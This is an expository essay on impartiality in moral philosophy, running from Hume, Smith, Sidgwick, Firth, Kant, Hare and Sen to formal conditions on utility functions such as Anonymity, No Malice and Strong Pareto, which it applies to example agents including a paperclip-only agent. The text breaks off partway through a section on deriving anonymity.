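# Impartiality in ethics and in the preferences of artificial agents

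## What impartiality is and how preferences are written down

Impartiality is a property of choices and judgements. A judge is impartial between two litigants when her ruling does not depend on which of them would gain from it. In moral philosophy, the word usually also implies that everyone's interests matter, and matter equally. Most people find this idea plausible but also think that they may, or even must, put their own children first. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, sorts the main ethical traditions by how they respond to this conflict. Some utilitarians accept only the strictly impartial perspective, while others defend some partiality as a means to greater overall welfare. Kantians derive impartiality from fairness and equal respect for persons, and tend to leave open how much partiality that allows. Aristotelians defend partiality as part of virtues such as friendship.

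In the twentieth century, economists restated impartiality as a condition on preferences that was precise enough to use in proofs. The condition can be applied to anything that has preferences, including artificial agents as well as people. It leaves out part of the ordinary concept of impartiality, which this section describes first.

### Impartial towards whom, and in what respect

In *Impartiality*, the moral philosopher Bernard Gert (2005) defines an agent A as impartial towards a group G in a respect R exactly when A's actions in that respect are not influenced by who in G gains or loses from them. This rules out one consideration but leaves open what should guide the choice instead. Later writers still argue over this definition.

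The word "impartial" has no definite meaning without R and G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a university professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her five children in the care she gives, but the same care is partial with regard to all the children in the street, since hers get far more of it. She may be impartial among the job applicants too, but there impartiality presumably means choosing on merit, which a parent ignores when looking after her children. The respect matters even when the group stays the same. Gert's example is a teacher who grades her students' exams impartially but favours boys over girls when she calls on people in class.

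Gert argues that someone can be impartial without treating like cases alike, though many philosophers would equate the two. His example is a baseball umpire who changes his strike zone every three innings, from wide to narrow and back to wide, always within the accepted interpretations of the rule. The umpire is a bad one because he treats like cases differently, but he is impartial between the teams so long as he doesn't care which team gains from the changes.

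Impartiality also does not determine which group, G, a person should be impartial towards. Gert argues that no method can pick G impartially, because the method would already need a group to be impartial towards. Kant counted only moral agents and Bentham all sentient beings, and two people who disagree about whether animals belong in the group may both be impartial towards the group they recognise. The formal conditions that economists use have the same gap, because they start with a list of individuals and do not determine who belongs on it. Even people who agree on the list may disagree about what to do, because rational people rank death, pain and disability differently. Gert points out that a split decision of the United States Supreme Court does not prove that one of the justices is biased.

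A more damaging objection, from Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, is that some good rules require us to consider who benefits. If a company rewards productivity, a manager can apply that rule impartially by looking at workers' output and ignoring whom she likes. Yet she seems not to be impartial on Gert's wording, because her decisions depend on which workers benefit. Gert could answer that the manager applies the rule impartially without treating the workers impartially. Hooker would prefer that Gert give up the claim that impartial treatment means ignoring who benefits. For Hooker, applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions that the rule marks as relevant.

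This seems right for rules about merit, and it covers the professor on her hiring committee, who is in the same position as the manager. But once a rule may specify who qualifies, how people are treated depends mostly on which rule is chosen, and Hooker accepts that one can impartially apply a rule that tells people to favour their friends and family.

### Moral impartiality

Impartiality in this sense is not specifically moral. Someone who picks an accountant on her friends' recommendations may be impartial among the local accountants with respect to gender, age or schooling. But her motive is self-interest, and nobody would praise her for moral impartiality.

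An impartial procedure can be the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who has to leave a family heirloom to one of two sons, Bill and Phil. Tossing a coin would be impartial, but if the parent has repeatedly promised the heirloom to Phil, the toss ignores Phil's claim, and most people would call it wrong. Words like "bias" and "prejudice" blur the difference between impartiality in general and the moral kind, because calling a choice unbiased already implies approval of what the chooser ignored.

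Moral impartiality therefore needs its own content, which is often taken to be equal concern. For Hooker, this means that benefits and harms of the same size have equal moral importance, whoever receives them. Gert denies that morality always demands this. He argues that nobody can relieve pain impartially with regard to all moral agents, but anyone can refrain from killing or deceiving any of them. He therefore limits the moral requirement of impartiality to rules that can be stated as prohibitions.

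Gert's argument is a good one against requiring agents to act impartially, but it has less force against requiring their preferences to be impartial. A doctor with a single dose of medicine cannot treat two patients, but she can regard either patient's recovery as equally good. Economists and decision theorists mostly study preferences, meaning how an agent ranks possible outcomes.

An agent is *negatively impartial* if its ranking of outcomes does not depend on which individuals benefit or suffer harm. An agent is *positively impartial* if it gives everyone's good equal and positive weight.

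Other writers use these terms differently. The Kant scholars Houston Smit and Mark Timmons have a "positive principle of impartiality", on which one should adopt maxims that show positive concern for the ends of others, and a "negative principle" against maxims that show negative concern for them. An agent who wished everyone equally ill would break their negative principle but still be negatively impartial in the sense above. Timmons sets out these ideas in his essay collection *Significance and System*. In a review of the book, Bader objects that this impartiality comes very close to a duty of beneficence. Bader also objects that it does not follow from the equal moral status of persons, since people who only had reason to pursue their own ends could have equal status too. Lange (2022) uses "negative partiality" to mean partiality that concerns the negative counterparts of personal relationships.

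### Outcomes, profiles and orderings

Suppose the parent could also sell the heirloom and split the money. Each of the three options leads to an *outcome*, a complete way things may turn out, including how well each person fares. A *welfare profile* lists only how well each person fares, with one number per person. With Bill's number first, the profile might be (9, 1) if Bill gets the heirloom, (1, 9) if Phil gets it, and (6, 6) if the parent sells it. The profiles (9, 1) and (1, 9) are *permutations* of each other because they contain the same welfare levels but assign them to different people. A condition that economists call *anonymity* requires an agent to rank two outcomes as equally good if their profiles are permutations of each other.

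The promise to Phil is part of the outcome, because giving the heirloom to Bill breaks it. The profile reflects the promise only to the extent that breaking it lowers somebody's number. So a parent who goes by the profiles alone, and does not care whose number is whose, must be indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it.

A *preference ordering* is a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. It is complete if the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive if an agent who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Theorists usually start from this relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

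Suppose two parents each rank three outcomes: Phil gets the heirloom, Bill gets it, or it is sold. The first parent prefers the sale and is indifferent between the sons. The second ranks Phil first, the sale second and Bill last. The second parent may be keeping a promise to Phil or may simply love him more, and the ordering is the same in both cases. Telling these motives apart requires rankings of other outcomes, such as those where the promise was made to Bill instead. Gert defines impartiality by what influences a choice, but an ordering records only the resulting ranking, so it reveals the influence only when it covers enough outcomes.

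### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A *utility function* represents a preference ordering in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for outcomes between which the agent is indifferent. The preferences of the parent who favours Phil could be written as 10 for Phil getting the heirloom, 9 for the sale and 0 for Bill getting it, or equally well as 10, 1 and 0. Both are correct because an *ordinal* utility function only ranks outcomes, so any change to the numbers that preserves their order represents the same preferences. The 9 therefore doesn't mean that this parent likes the sale nearly as much as Phil getting the heirloom.

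To give the gaps a meaning, theorists ask the agent about risk. A *lottery* is a gamble that yields outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{EU}(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, u(x_i).$$

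Expected utility theory holds that agents rank lotteries, or ought to rank them, by expected utility. Value here means value according to the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, so the theory fits a selfish agent as well as an impartial one. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, often assume this view of preference and rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes.

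Suppose the parent who favours Phil is indifferent between selling the heirloom and a lottery that gives it to Phil with probability 0.4 and to Bill with probability 0.6. If Phil's getting it has utility 1 and Bill's getting it has utility 0, the sale must have utility 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

The end points 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 20 and adding 5 gives 25, 13 and 5, which imply the same choices, since 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 is again 13. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.16 and 0, which preserves their order but not the choices they imply. The lottery now has expected utility 0.4 and the sale only 0.16, so the parent should prefer the lottery, but by assumption he is indifferent between them.

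This is a *cardinal* utility function. The only changes allowed are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. These changes preserve the ratios of differences between utilities. For example, the difference between the sale and Phil's getting the heirloom is one and a half times the difference between Bill's getting it and the sale, both on the scale from 0 to 1 (0.6 against 0.4) and on the scale from 5 to 25 (12 against 8).

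The figure of 0.4 records how the parent would gamble, but it takes a separate argument to show that it also measures how good the sale is, in the parent's eyes or for anybody else. Economists name this kind of utility after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and *Expected utility* (2002) quotes two early warnings about it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In 1954 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, cautioned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk.

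### Comparing one person with another

Cardinal utility puts one agent's preferences on a scale but does not relate that scale to anyone else's. The profiles for Bill and Phil relied on the unstated assumption of a common scale. Saying that Phil would gain more from the heirloom than Bill would is an *interpersonal comparison*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of gains, like this one, from comparisons of levels, such as the claim that Phil with the heirloom would be exactly as well off as Bill with it. Arrow held that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning.

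The economist Amartya Sen stated such positions exactly by asking, for each one, which changes to the numbers lose no information. The table applies four possibilities to the heirloom.

| Change to the numbers | Harmless if | Bill gets it | Phil gets it | Sale | Totals, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (6, 6) | 10, 10, 12 |
| Square every number | only levels are comparable between persons | (81, 1) | (1, 81) | (36, 36) | 82, 82, 72 |
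| Add 100 to Bill's numbers | only gains are comparable between persons | (109, 1) | (101, 9) | (106, 6) | 110, 110, 112 |
| Multiply Bill's numbers by 10 | nothing is comparable between persons | (90, 1) | (10, 9) | (60, 6) | 91, 19, 66 |

If every number is squared, the two gifts are still permutations of each other, but the sale drops from the highest total to the lowest. Adding 100 to Bill's numbers keeps the sale ahead by exactly 2, but the gifts are no longer permutations. Multiplying Bill's numbers by 10 also stops the gifts from being permutations, and it changes how the outcomes rank by total. So calling two outcomes permutations of the same welfare levels requires comparing levels between people, and adding up welfare requires comparing gains between people. Someone who agrees with Arrow can still require a voting rule to ignore who cast which ballot, but can't say that Bill's getting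 the heirloom and Phil's getting it are the same pattern of welfare with the names exchanged.

Whether welfare can be compared between people depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify because each person experiences only their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one could put everyone on the same scale by assigning one number to getting what they most want and another to getting what they least want. That makes the comparison a matter of fact, but it equates a modest person living happily on cheap food with someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which is not obviously fair to either of them.

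## The impartial judge as a standard for morality, 1751 to 1981

Someone has to compare what Bill and Phil would each gain from the heirloom, and a parent who loves Phil more is a poor choice. Long before economists asked for a common scale, moral philosophers imagined a judge with no stake in such disputes and took a moral judgement to be what that judge would say. How informative this standard is depends on how the judge is described, and the description changed considerably between 1751 and 1981.

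### Hume's common point of view

In the conclusion to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared calling a man an enemy with calling him vicious. A speaker who calls the man his enemy expresses a hostility that comes from his own situation and that nobody else has to share. If he calls the man vicious, he expects every listener to agree, so he must leave his private position and choose a point of view he shares with them.

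In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume had already explained why people need such a point of view. He traced moral approval to sympathy, by which one person's feelings pass to another. He raised the objection that sympathy is stronger towards friends and countrymen than towards strangers, yet people approve of the same virtue equally in China and in England. He answered that people correct for distance, as they do with their eyes. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody calls it less beautiful. Similarly, a man may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without ranking the servant's character higher, because he knows that Brutus would move him more at close quarters. Hume thought that people could not even converse on reasonable terms if each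 spoke only from his own position.

Hume's judge sets aside his own interests and his closeness to the people concerned. He feels sympathy with anyone who has dealings with the person being judged, whether they are his friends or strangers. He is otherwise an ordinary human being, and Hume admits that people's feelings often lag behind this standard and that sometimes they manage to correct only their language.

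The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this amounts to much impartiality. Someone who believes that the powerful have rights which common people lack may expect everyone who judges correctly to agree with him, so his elitism fits the common point of view. This objection would succeed if Hume asked only for expected agreement, but he also says that the agreement should come from humanity, a concern for others that everyone has to some degree and that extends to all mankind. Someone who appeals to this feeling is claiming that a person's character tends to harm society. The elitist would therefore have to argue that these special rights are good for society. He could still try, because Hume does not specify how much each person's good contributes to society's.

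### Smith's spectator

Hume's judge mostly assesses other people. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), was more interested in how people judge themselves. Smith says they begin by criticising others, find that others criticise them too, and learn to see their own conduct as others do. He thought a man who grew up alone would have no more idea of his own character than of his own face. In Smith's account, a person examines his own conduct by dividing himself into a spectator who judges and an agent who is judged.

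The spectator's verdict can differ from public opinion. Smith argues that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. A man whose good deed nobody knows about can still approve of himself, because he considers how others would regard him if they were better informed. The imagined spectator therefore knows things that real onlookers often do not, above all the agent's motives.

The spectator has no connection with the parties. Smith compares judging between conflicting interests to judging sizes in a landscape seen through a window. The woods and mountains seem smaller than the room, and the viewer can compare them properly only by imagining a place about equally far from both. Smith also imagines a humane European who learns that an earthquake has swallowed up China. He would express his sorrow, reflect on the precariousness of life and then sleep soundly, whereas the prospect of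 losing his little finger tomorrow would keep him awake. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people to save the finger. Hume would presumably attribute this horror to the feeling of humanity. Smith thinks that feeling is far too weak to overcome self-love, and attributes the horror to reason and conscience, through which a person recognises that he is "but one of the multitude".

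Smith does not judge acts by adding up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight. He holds that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain much more than the rich man would lose. He also does not want people to feel equally about everyone. In his view, a father who felt no more at the death of his own son than at the death of another man's son would earn strong disapproval. Smith even thinks it useless to be anxious about people we can neither help nor harm.

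Smith's spectator judges whether a person's feeling or action is fitting for that person, and some feelings are fitting only for a father, so a judge without favourites can approve of favouritism in others. Economists' conditions on preferences apply to rankings of outcomes, which Smith's spectator never provides.

### Sidgwick's point of view of the Universe

Hume's and Smith's judges are still people looking from somewhere. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, removed the location as well. He wrote of the point of view "(if I may say so) of the Universe", and he proposed two principles that he found evident:

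- **Equal importance.** From the point of view of the Universe, no individual's good is more important than any other's.
- **General aim.** A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as he can achieve it, and not merely at some part of it.

Sidgwick replaces the judge's human position with a benevolent aim and considers how far that aim should reach. He reports that utilitarians generally followed Bentham in extending it to every being capable of pleasure and pain.

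Taken literally, the principle of equal importance would also be true if nobody's good mattered at all. The principle of general aim rules that out by requiring us to promote good, so only the two principles together come close to positive impartiality.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good matters equally from the point of view of the Universe, and that rational beings can occupy that point of view in imagination, but he doubts that this leads to the general aim. He asks why that point of view should dominate their decisions. Each person also has her own life to live, and her own perspective may give her reasons that don't depend on the impersonal one. It doesn't seem contradictory for a botanist to believe that her research matters no more to the world than her neighbour's novel does, and still spend her days on the research.

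Nagel's doubt is hard to answer using only Sidgwick's principles. Sidgwick says that each individual's good is equally important *from the point of view of the Universe*, but he states the general aim without this qualification. He therefore needs to explain why the botanist should act from that point of view rather than her own. Sidgwick says the general aim is self-evident, but Nagel questions whether it is.

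As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Sidgwick may have meant only that people are *morally* bound to aim at the general good. The botanist could then have good non-moral reasons for her research. But this narrower claim needs a defence too, since many people regard loyalty to family and friends as part of morality.

### Firth's ideal observer and the problem of circularity

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth used the judge to define moral words. On his theory, to call an action right is to say that *any* ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The theory does not require that such an observer exist. Firth gave the observer these traits:

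- omniscience about non-moral facts
- "omnipercipience", the ability to imagine all those facts vividly
- disinterestedness, meaning that the observer has no particular interests at all
- dispassionateness, meaning that the observer cannot experience emotions
- consistency
- normality in every other respect.

Firth gives the judge unlimited knowledge and imagination, which Hume and Smith did not, and removes the feelings their judges relied on to judge. Critics have doubted that such a being would care about anything. Firth's contemporary Richard Brandt required only that the judge be in a calm frame of mind.

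In Firth's definition, "any ideal observer" means every ideal observer. If two ideal observers reacted differently to the same action, it would be false that all of them approve of it and false that all of them disapprove. The theory therefore yields moral verdicts only where the listed traits are enough to make all ideal observers agree.

The observer's omniscience must also stop at non-moral facts, because an observer who knew which actions are right couldn't help define "right". The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made this point against ideal observer theories in 1959. Suppose a defender, worried about the cold judge on Firth's list, makes the observer practically wise. A wise observer judges moral questions properly. But if proper judgements are defined as those the ideal observer would make, the definition is circular. Someone who isn't wise also can't use it, because she doesn't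 know what a wise observer would say.

John Stuart Mill had come close to the same circular reasoning in 1861, when he explained impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. This is a defensible account of the word, and it resembles Hooker's view of applying a rule impartially. But it cannot help anyone find out which considerations ought to count.

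The objection does not apply to every added trait. Compassion, for instance, can be defined without moral terms, as caring about suffering. But a defender would still have to choose between an observer who cares equally about everyone and one who cares more about her compatriots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty about loyalty to one's country. A patriotic observer cannot guide foreigners, and one without loyalties may not be able to guide people who have them. Either choice settles a question that the observer was supposed to answer.

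Even with a satisfactory list of the observer's traits, nobody could be sure they had judged as the observer would. Marilyn Friedman argues that people have no independent way to confirm that they have reached this impartial standpoint.

### Universalizability and the consistent racist

In 1785, Immanuel Kant put a condition on moral judgements instead of describing the judge. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare later named this condition *universalizability*. Roughly, someone who judges that a person A ought to do X in situation S must stand by this judgement whether she is A, someone A's action affects, or a neutral bystander. For example, a landlord who insists that tenants must keep their contracts has to admit that he must keep his.

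This stops people from making exceptions for themselves, but it does not yet stop them from discounting others. Suppose a racist believes that the well-being of one race objectively matters more than that of other races. The weakest version of universalizability requires only that he sincerely think his judgement correct from every perspective. He meets this requirement because he thinks that everyone ought to agree with him, including the people who would suffer for it. Yet he is not even negatively impartial, because he would rank the outcome differently if a member of the race he favours swapped welfare levels with somebody of another race.

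We could strengthen the condition by asking what the racist *would* endorse if he were actually in other people's positions. He would then almost certainly fail, since people rarely accept that their own well-being counts for less because of their race. But hardly any moral judgement passes this stronger test. An egalitarian who imagines occupying every position must include the racist's, and in that position, with his convictions, she would reject equality. She could restrict the test to the positions of reasonable people, but if reasonable people are those with sound moral views, this brings back Broad's circle.

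Kant's own test is whether a person could will without contradiction that everyone act on the maxim of their action, meaning the principle on which they act. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would take a promise seriously, and there would be no promises left to abuse. The test does not rely on psychology, and whether there is a contradiction does not depend on who applies it.

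The test seems to allow some wrong acts and forbid some good ones. Kant wanted it to rule out a maxim of never helping people in need, because everyone will sometimes need help to achieve their ends. But this shows that willing such a law would be imprudent, not that it would be contradictory. It isn't obvious that the racist fails the test either, since a world in which everyone favours his own race is easy to conceive, and he could want to live in it. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that the test also seems to forbid releasing a debtor from his debt out of generosity. If every creditor did so, lending would presumably stop and there would be no debts to forgive. Kantians such as Barbara Herman and Christine Korsgaard have tried to repair the argument.

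### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare combined universalizability with an ideal judge. His "archangel" has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses", so he is free of bias and error and knows everything, including what everyone affected wants. The archangel considers an action from every position, as in the strengthened version of universalizability, but does not require everyone to endorse it. He looks for the action with the best balance of satisfied over frustrated preferences, counting those of animals as well as people. Hare belongs to the tradition of utilitarians who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, acknowledged *The Methods of Ethics* as a vital source.

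Weighing preferences lets the archangel reach verdicts where unanimity is impossible. The racist's preference now counts like anyone else's, and he loses when his victims' preferences outweigh it. The preferences of enough racists, if strong enough, could in principle outweigh those of a small minority.

The archangel's method also depends on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Superhuman knowledge helps with this only if there are facts about how those strengths compare, and Arrow denied that such facts exist.

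Hare thought that universalizability leads to this utilitarian method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers remain doubtful, because universalizability is a formal requirement and the method is a substantive and very demanding kind of impartiality. Their doubt seems justified, since universalizability only requires someone to judge like cases alike, whichever position she holds. Hare's method needs the further assumption that she should settle conflicts by weighing everyone's preferences on one scale, and the racist who passes the weakest version of universalizability has not accepted that assumption.

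### Sen's open and closed impartiality

One person has to imagine each of these judges. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that this cannot work, because everyone reasons from some social position and nobody can fully adopt the point of view of people in very different positions. Amartya Sen proposes consulting more people to address this kind of limitation.

Sen calls impartiality *closed* if the assessment is confined to a fixed group, and *open* if it also takes adequate account of viewpoints from outside the group. His main example of closed impartiality is the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, in which the members of a society choose its principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Sen agrees that this makes people look beyond their own interests. But the participants know that they all belong to one society, and he objects that the procedure does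 little to expose prejudices that the whole group shares, because no outsider is there to question them.

Sen finds the open alternative in Smith, and quotes his remark that we must try to view things "with the eyes of other people". In Smith's text, the sentence is about how a person examines his own feelings and motives, so it is open to dispute whether it supports a theory of public reasoning. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, calls Sen's understanding of the spectator one-sided. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account of public reasoning*, also find it somewhat unfaithful to Smith, but compatible with his analysis. They place Sen's spectator nearer to what Smith called the "man without", the real onlooker who praises or blames, than to the "man within", the imagined judge of conscience. This seems right, since Sen wants to hear from distant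 people, while conscience as Smith describes it can work in private. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, objects instead to treating Smith's spectator as something like Rawls's choosers. Participants in a society are always biased, so Rawls has to give them an artificial impartiality.

Sen's criticism of Rawls could be right even if Sen misreads Smith. Rawls's theory partly answers it with a second agreement, in which representatives of different societies choose fair rules for international relations without knowing which society is theirs. This protects foreigners from some bad treatment, but it doesn't give them a say when a society chooses its own principles. Elmore (2025) argues in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* that Rawls's theory still has plenty of room for open impartiality.

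Open impartiality widens the range of people who are heard, without necessarily widening the range of those whose welfare counts. An assembly that listened to every person on Earth could still agree to ignore animals, which cannot contribute a viewpoint to a discussion of justice. Sidgwick's utilitarianism covers animals because they can suffer.

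## Negative and positive impartiality as conditions on preferences

A judge may have no favourites because she cares about everyone equally or because she cares about no one. Firth's ideal observer, who has no particular interests and no emotions, seems to be the second kind. Brandt objected in 1979 that it is unclear why a purely disinterested being would support any moral system.

A year earlier, M. C. Henberg's *Impartiality* (1978) had argued more generally that social theorists were so preoccupied with securing impartiality that they had lost sight of why anyone wanted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henberg thought that most if not all procedural accounts confuse impartiality with disinterest or impersonality, and so ultimately with indifference. He also held that justice requires reasonable as well as impartial treatment. A court that sent every accused person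 to prison for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them all alike and still be unjust.

Firth considered making his observer loving and compassionate but decided against it, for a reason quoted in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018). He thought these virtues may make someone a better person without making him a better judge. In his view, they are valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and his observer already has both.

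This reply explains why compassionate judges tend to understand the facts better. But Firth's observer could vividly imagine a stranger's toothache and still not care whether it stopped, so the reply doesn't explain why a judge who had all the facts and no compassion would prefer one outcome to another.

The objection damages Firth's view more than other ideal observer theories, since Henberg knew of no other philosopher who would deny the observer general benevolence. Campbell explicitly adds benevolence, which he defines as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This definition combines care with impartiality, and neither guarantees the other. For example, a father may care a great deal about his own children's welfare and not at all about anyone else's.

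The Encyclopedia suggests that Brandt's objection also applies to Rawls, whose choosers do not know who they will be. The objection seems weaker against Rawls, because his choosers still want their own lives to go well and so are not indifferent to how people will fare in their society.

### Smit and Timmons's two principles

Some Kantians try to derive concern for others from the equal status of persons. In *Kant's Grounding Project in The Doctrine of Virtue* (2017), Smit and Timmons start from Kant's command to treat humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. They take this to mean that all rational agents have a special and equal dignity. They infer that facts about one person's humanity give reasons to anyone relevantly situated, not only to that person. Other people's legitimate ends, especially their needs, therefore have a claim on us.

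This leads to two principles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The positive principle requires positive concern for others' ends, and the negative principle forbids negative concern for them. Someone who resolves to ruin a rival breaks the negative principle. Someone who resolves never to help or harm anybody breaks only the positive one.

Smit and Timmons then derive a duty of beneficence, which requires people to promote the well-being of others in need without hoping for something in return. It is an imperfect duty, so nobody has to do everything they can to help.

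Besides doubting that equal status supports these principles, Bader objects to the step from the principles to beneficence. Suppose a woman wants to learn the piano and her neighbour helps her. On the Kantian account, her reason to practise comes from her desire, while her neighbour's reason to help comes from respect for her humanity. If so, they do not share a reason, although the derivation requires them to. Bader also worries that the duty becomes too demanding. Kantians rank reasons based on humanity above reasons based on desire, which suggests that people must always put others' happiness before their own. Smit and Timmons answer that reasons of this kind favour an action without requiring it, but Bader thinks they have not shown where that distinction comes from.

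These objections concern how Smit and Timmons support their principles, and someone could accept the principles on other grounds. But the principles would still not amount to negative or positive impartiality, because Smit and Timmons use "positive" and "negative" for the kind of concern a person shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead suggests defining impartiality negatively, by what has no influence on a choice, and describes equal consideration of everyone's claims as a much stronger requirement.

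The two contrasts do not always coincide. A woman who gladly helps strangers, but helps her brother ten times as readily, shows positive concern for everyone and negative concern for nobody, so she plausibly satisfies both of Smit and Timmons's principles. Yet she is not negatively impartial, because it matters to her who benefits.

### Three conditions on a utility function

We can state the difference between having no favourites and caring about people as conditions on a utility function. Let $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be a welfare profile for $n$ people, and let $U(w)$ be the utility that an agent assigns to it while everything else about the outcome stays the same. For a permutation $\pi$, let $\pi(w)$ be the permuted profile. The conditions are:

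- *Anonymity*: $U(\pi(w)) = U(w)$ for every profile $w$ and every permutation $\pi$.
- *No Malice*: if $w_i \le v_i$ for every person $i$, then $U(w) \le U(v)$.
- *Strong Pareto*: if $w_i \le v_i$ for every person $i$, and $w_j < v_j$ for at least one person $j$, then $U(w) < U(v)$.

No Malice implies that (6, 1) never has higher utility than (6, 6), so the agent never prefers an outcome merely because somebody fares worse in it. Strong Pareto implies that (6, 6) has strictly higher utility than (6, 1). Strong Pareto therefore implies No Malice, but No Malice is still useful because it distinguishes indifferent agents from hostile ones.

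Only Anonymity requires comparing one person's welfare level with another's. For the other two conditions, it is enough to compare each person's own welfare across outcomes, so even Arrow, who thought interpersonal comparisons meaningless, could accept them.

This text's own proposal is that Anonymity represents negative impartiality, and that Anonymity together with Strong Pareto represents positive impartiality. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, use "impartiality" more narrowly, calling Anonymity a condition of impartiality but Strong Pareto a condition of sensitivity or efficiency.

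No Malice resembles Smit and Timmons's negative principle, and Strong Pareto resembles their positive one. But their principles apply to maxims, which include the agent's purpose. One man may help his neighbour out of concern, and another only because he expects a favour in return. The neighbour may fare equally well in both cases, but only the first man acts on the unselfish maxim that beneficence requires.

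An agent can also rank outcomes impartially and still do something that Kantians forbid. Suppose that committing one murder would prevent five. A utilitarian would usually rank the outcome with one murder higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can accept such a ranking and deny that it settles all our moral obligations. The philosopher Paul Hurley similarly distinguishes two kinds of equal concern. Impersonal concern is appropriate for judging states of affairs as better or worse, and interpersonal concern, which includes people's claims not to be interfered with, is appropriate for judging actions as right or wrong. The three conditions are conditions of impersonal concern.

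### Five agents

The table applies the conditions to five agents. In the last row, the agent is person 1.

| Agent | Utility of a profile | Anonymity | No Malice | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about paperclips | The same for every profile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants everyone to suffer | $-(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$ | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian | $w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
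| Maximin | $\min(w_1, \dots, w_n)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts itself tenfold | $10w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$ | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent that cares only about paperclips is the indifferent judge whom Henberg and Brandt worried about. It satisfies Anonymity because no one's welfare affects its utility. It also satisfies No Malice, which rules out preferring harm for its own sake, but it would still harm everyone if doing so produced one more paperclip.

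This agent also shows why Anonymity has to hold everything else fixed. The agent prefers (1, 9) with a hundred paperclips to (9, 1) with five, and these profiles are permutations of each other. If Anonymity applied to any two outcomes with permuted profiles, whatever else differed between them, the agent would violate it even though it doesn't care who benefits.

The agent that wants everyone to suffer prefers (2, 2) to (8, 8) and is indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9). It gives everyone's good equal but negative weight, which is why positive impartiality requires the weight to be positive as well as equal.

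A maximin agent judges a profile by the welfare of the worst-off person. It assigns utility 4 to both (4, 5) and (4, 17), so it violates Strong Pareto. But it is not indifferent to people in the way the paperclip agent is, because its utility rises whenever everyone fares better. If positive impartiality required only this, the maximin agent would qualify and the paperclip agent would not. Strong Pareto still seems the better condition, because positive impartiality gives positive weight to *everyone's* good, and the maximin agent gives no weight to the second person's gain from 5 to 17.

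The agent that counts its own welfare tenfold gives everyone's good positive weight but violates Anonymity. With one other person, it assigns utility 91 to (9, 1) and 19 to (1, 9). Multiplying Bill's welfare numbers by 10 gave the same totals, so these utilities could also belong to a utilitarian who measures Bill's welfare in units a tenth of the size. We can call the agent partial only if there is a common scale for comparing people's gains.

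Economists often use a similar weighted sum for policies that affect several generations, with smaller weights for later generations. Many critics object that this discounting is not impartial. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson report this objection in *The Value of Limited Altruism* and suggest representing limited altruism instead by maximising the appropriate value function subject to lower bounds on some people's utility. An agent could then rank outcomes impartially and still refuse to sacrifice more than a certain amount of its own welfare.

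### Deriving anonymity

Goodman and Lederman study a different condition from Anonymity, which they call Permutation Invariance. It requires an agent's ranking of any two outcomes to stay the same if we permute both of them in the same way. Writing $w \succeq v$ for "$w$ is at least as good as $v$", the condition is

$$w \succeq v \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi(w) \succeq \pi(v).$$

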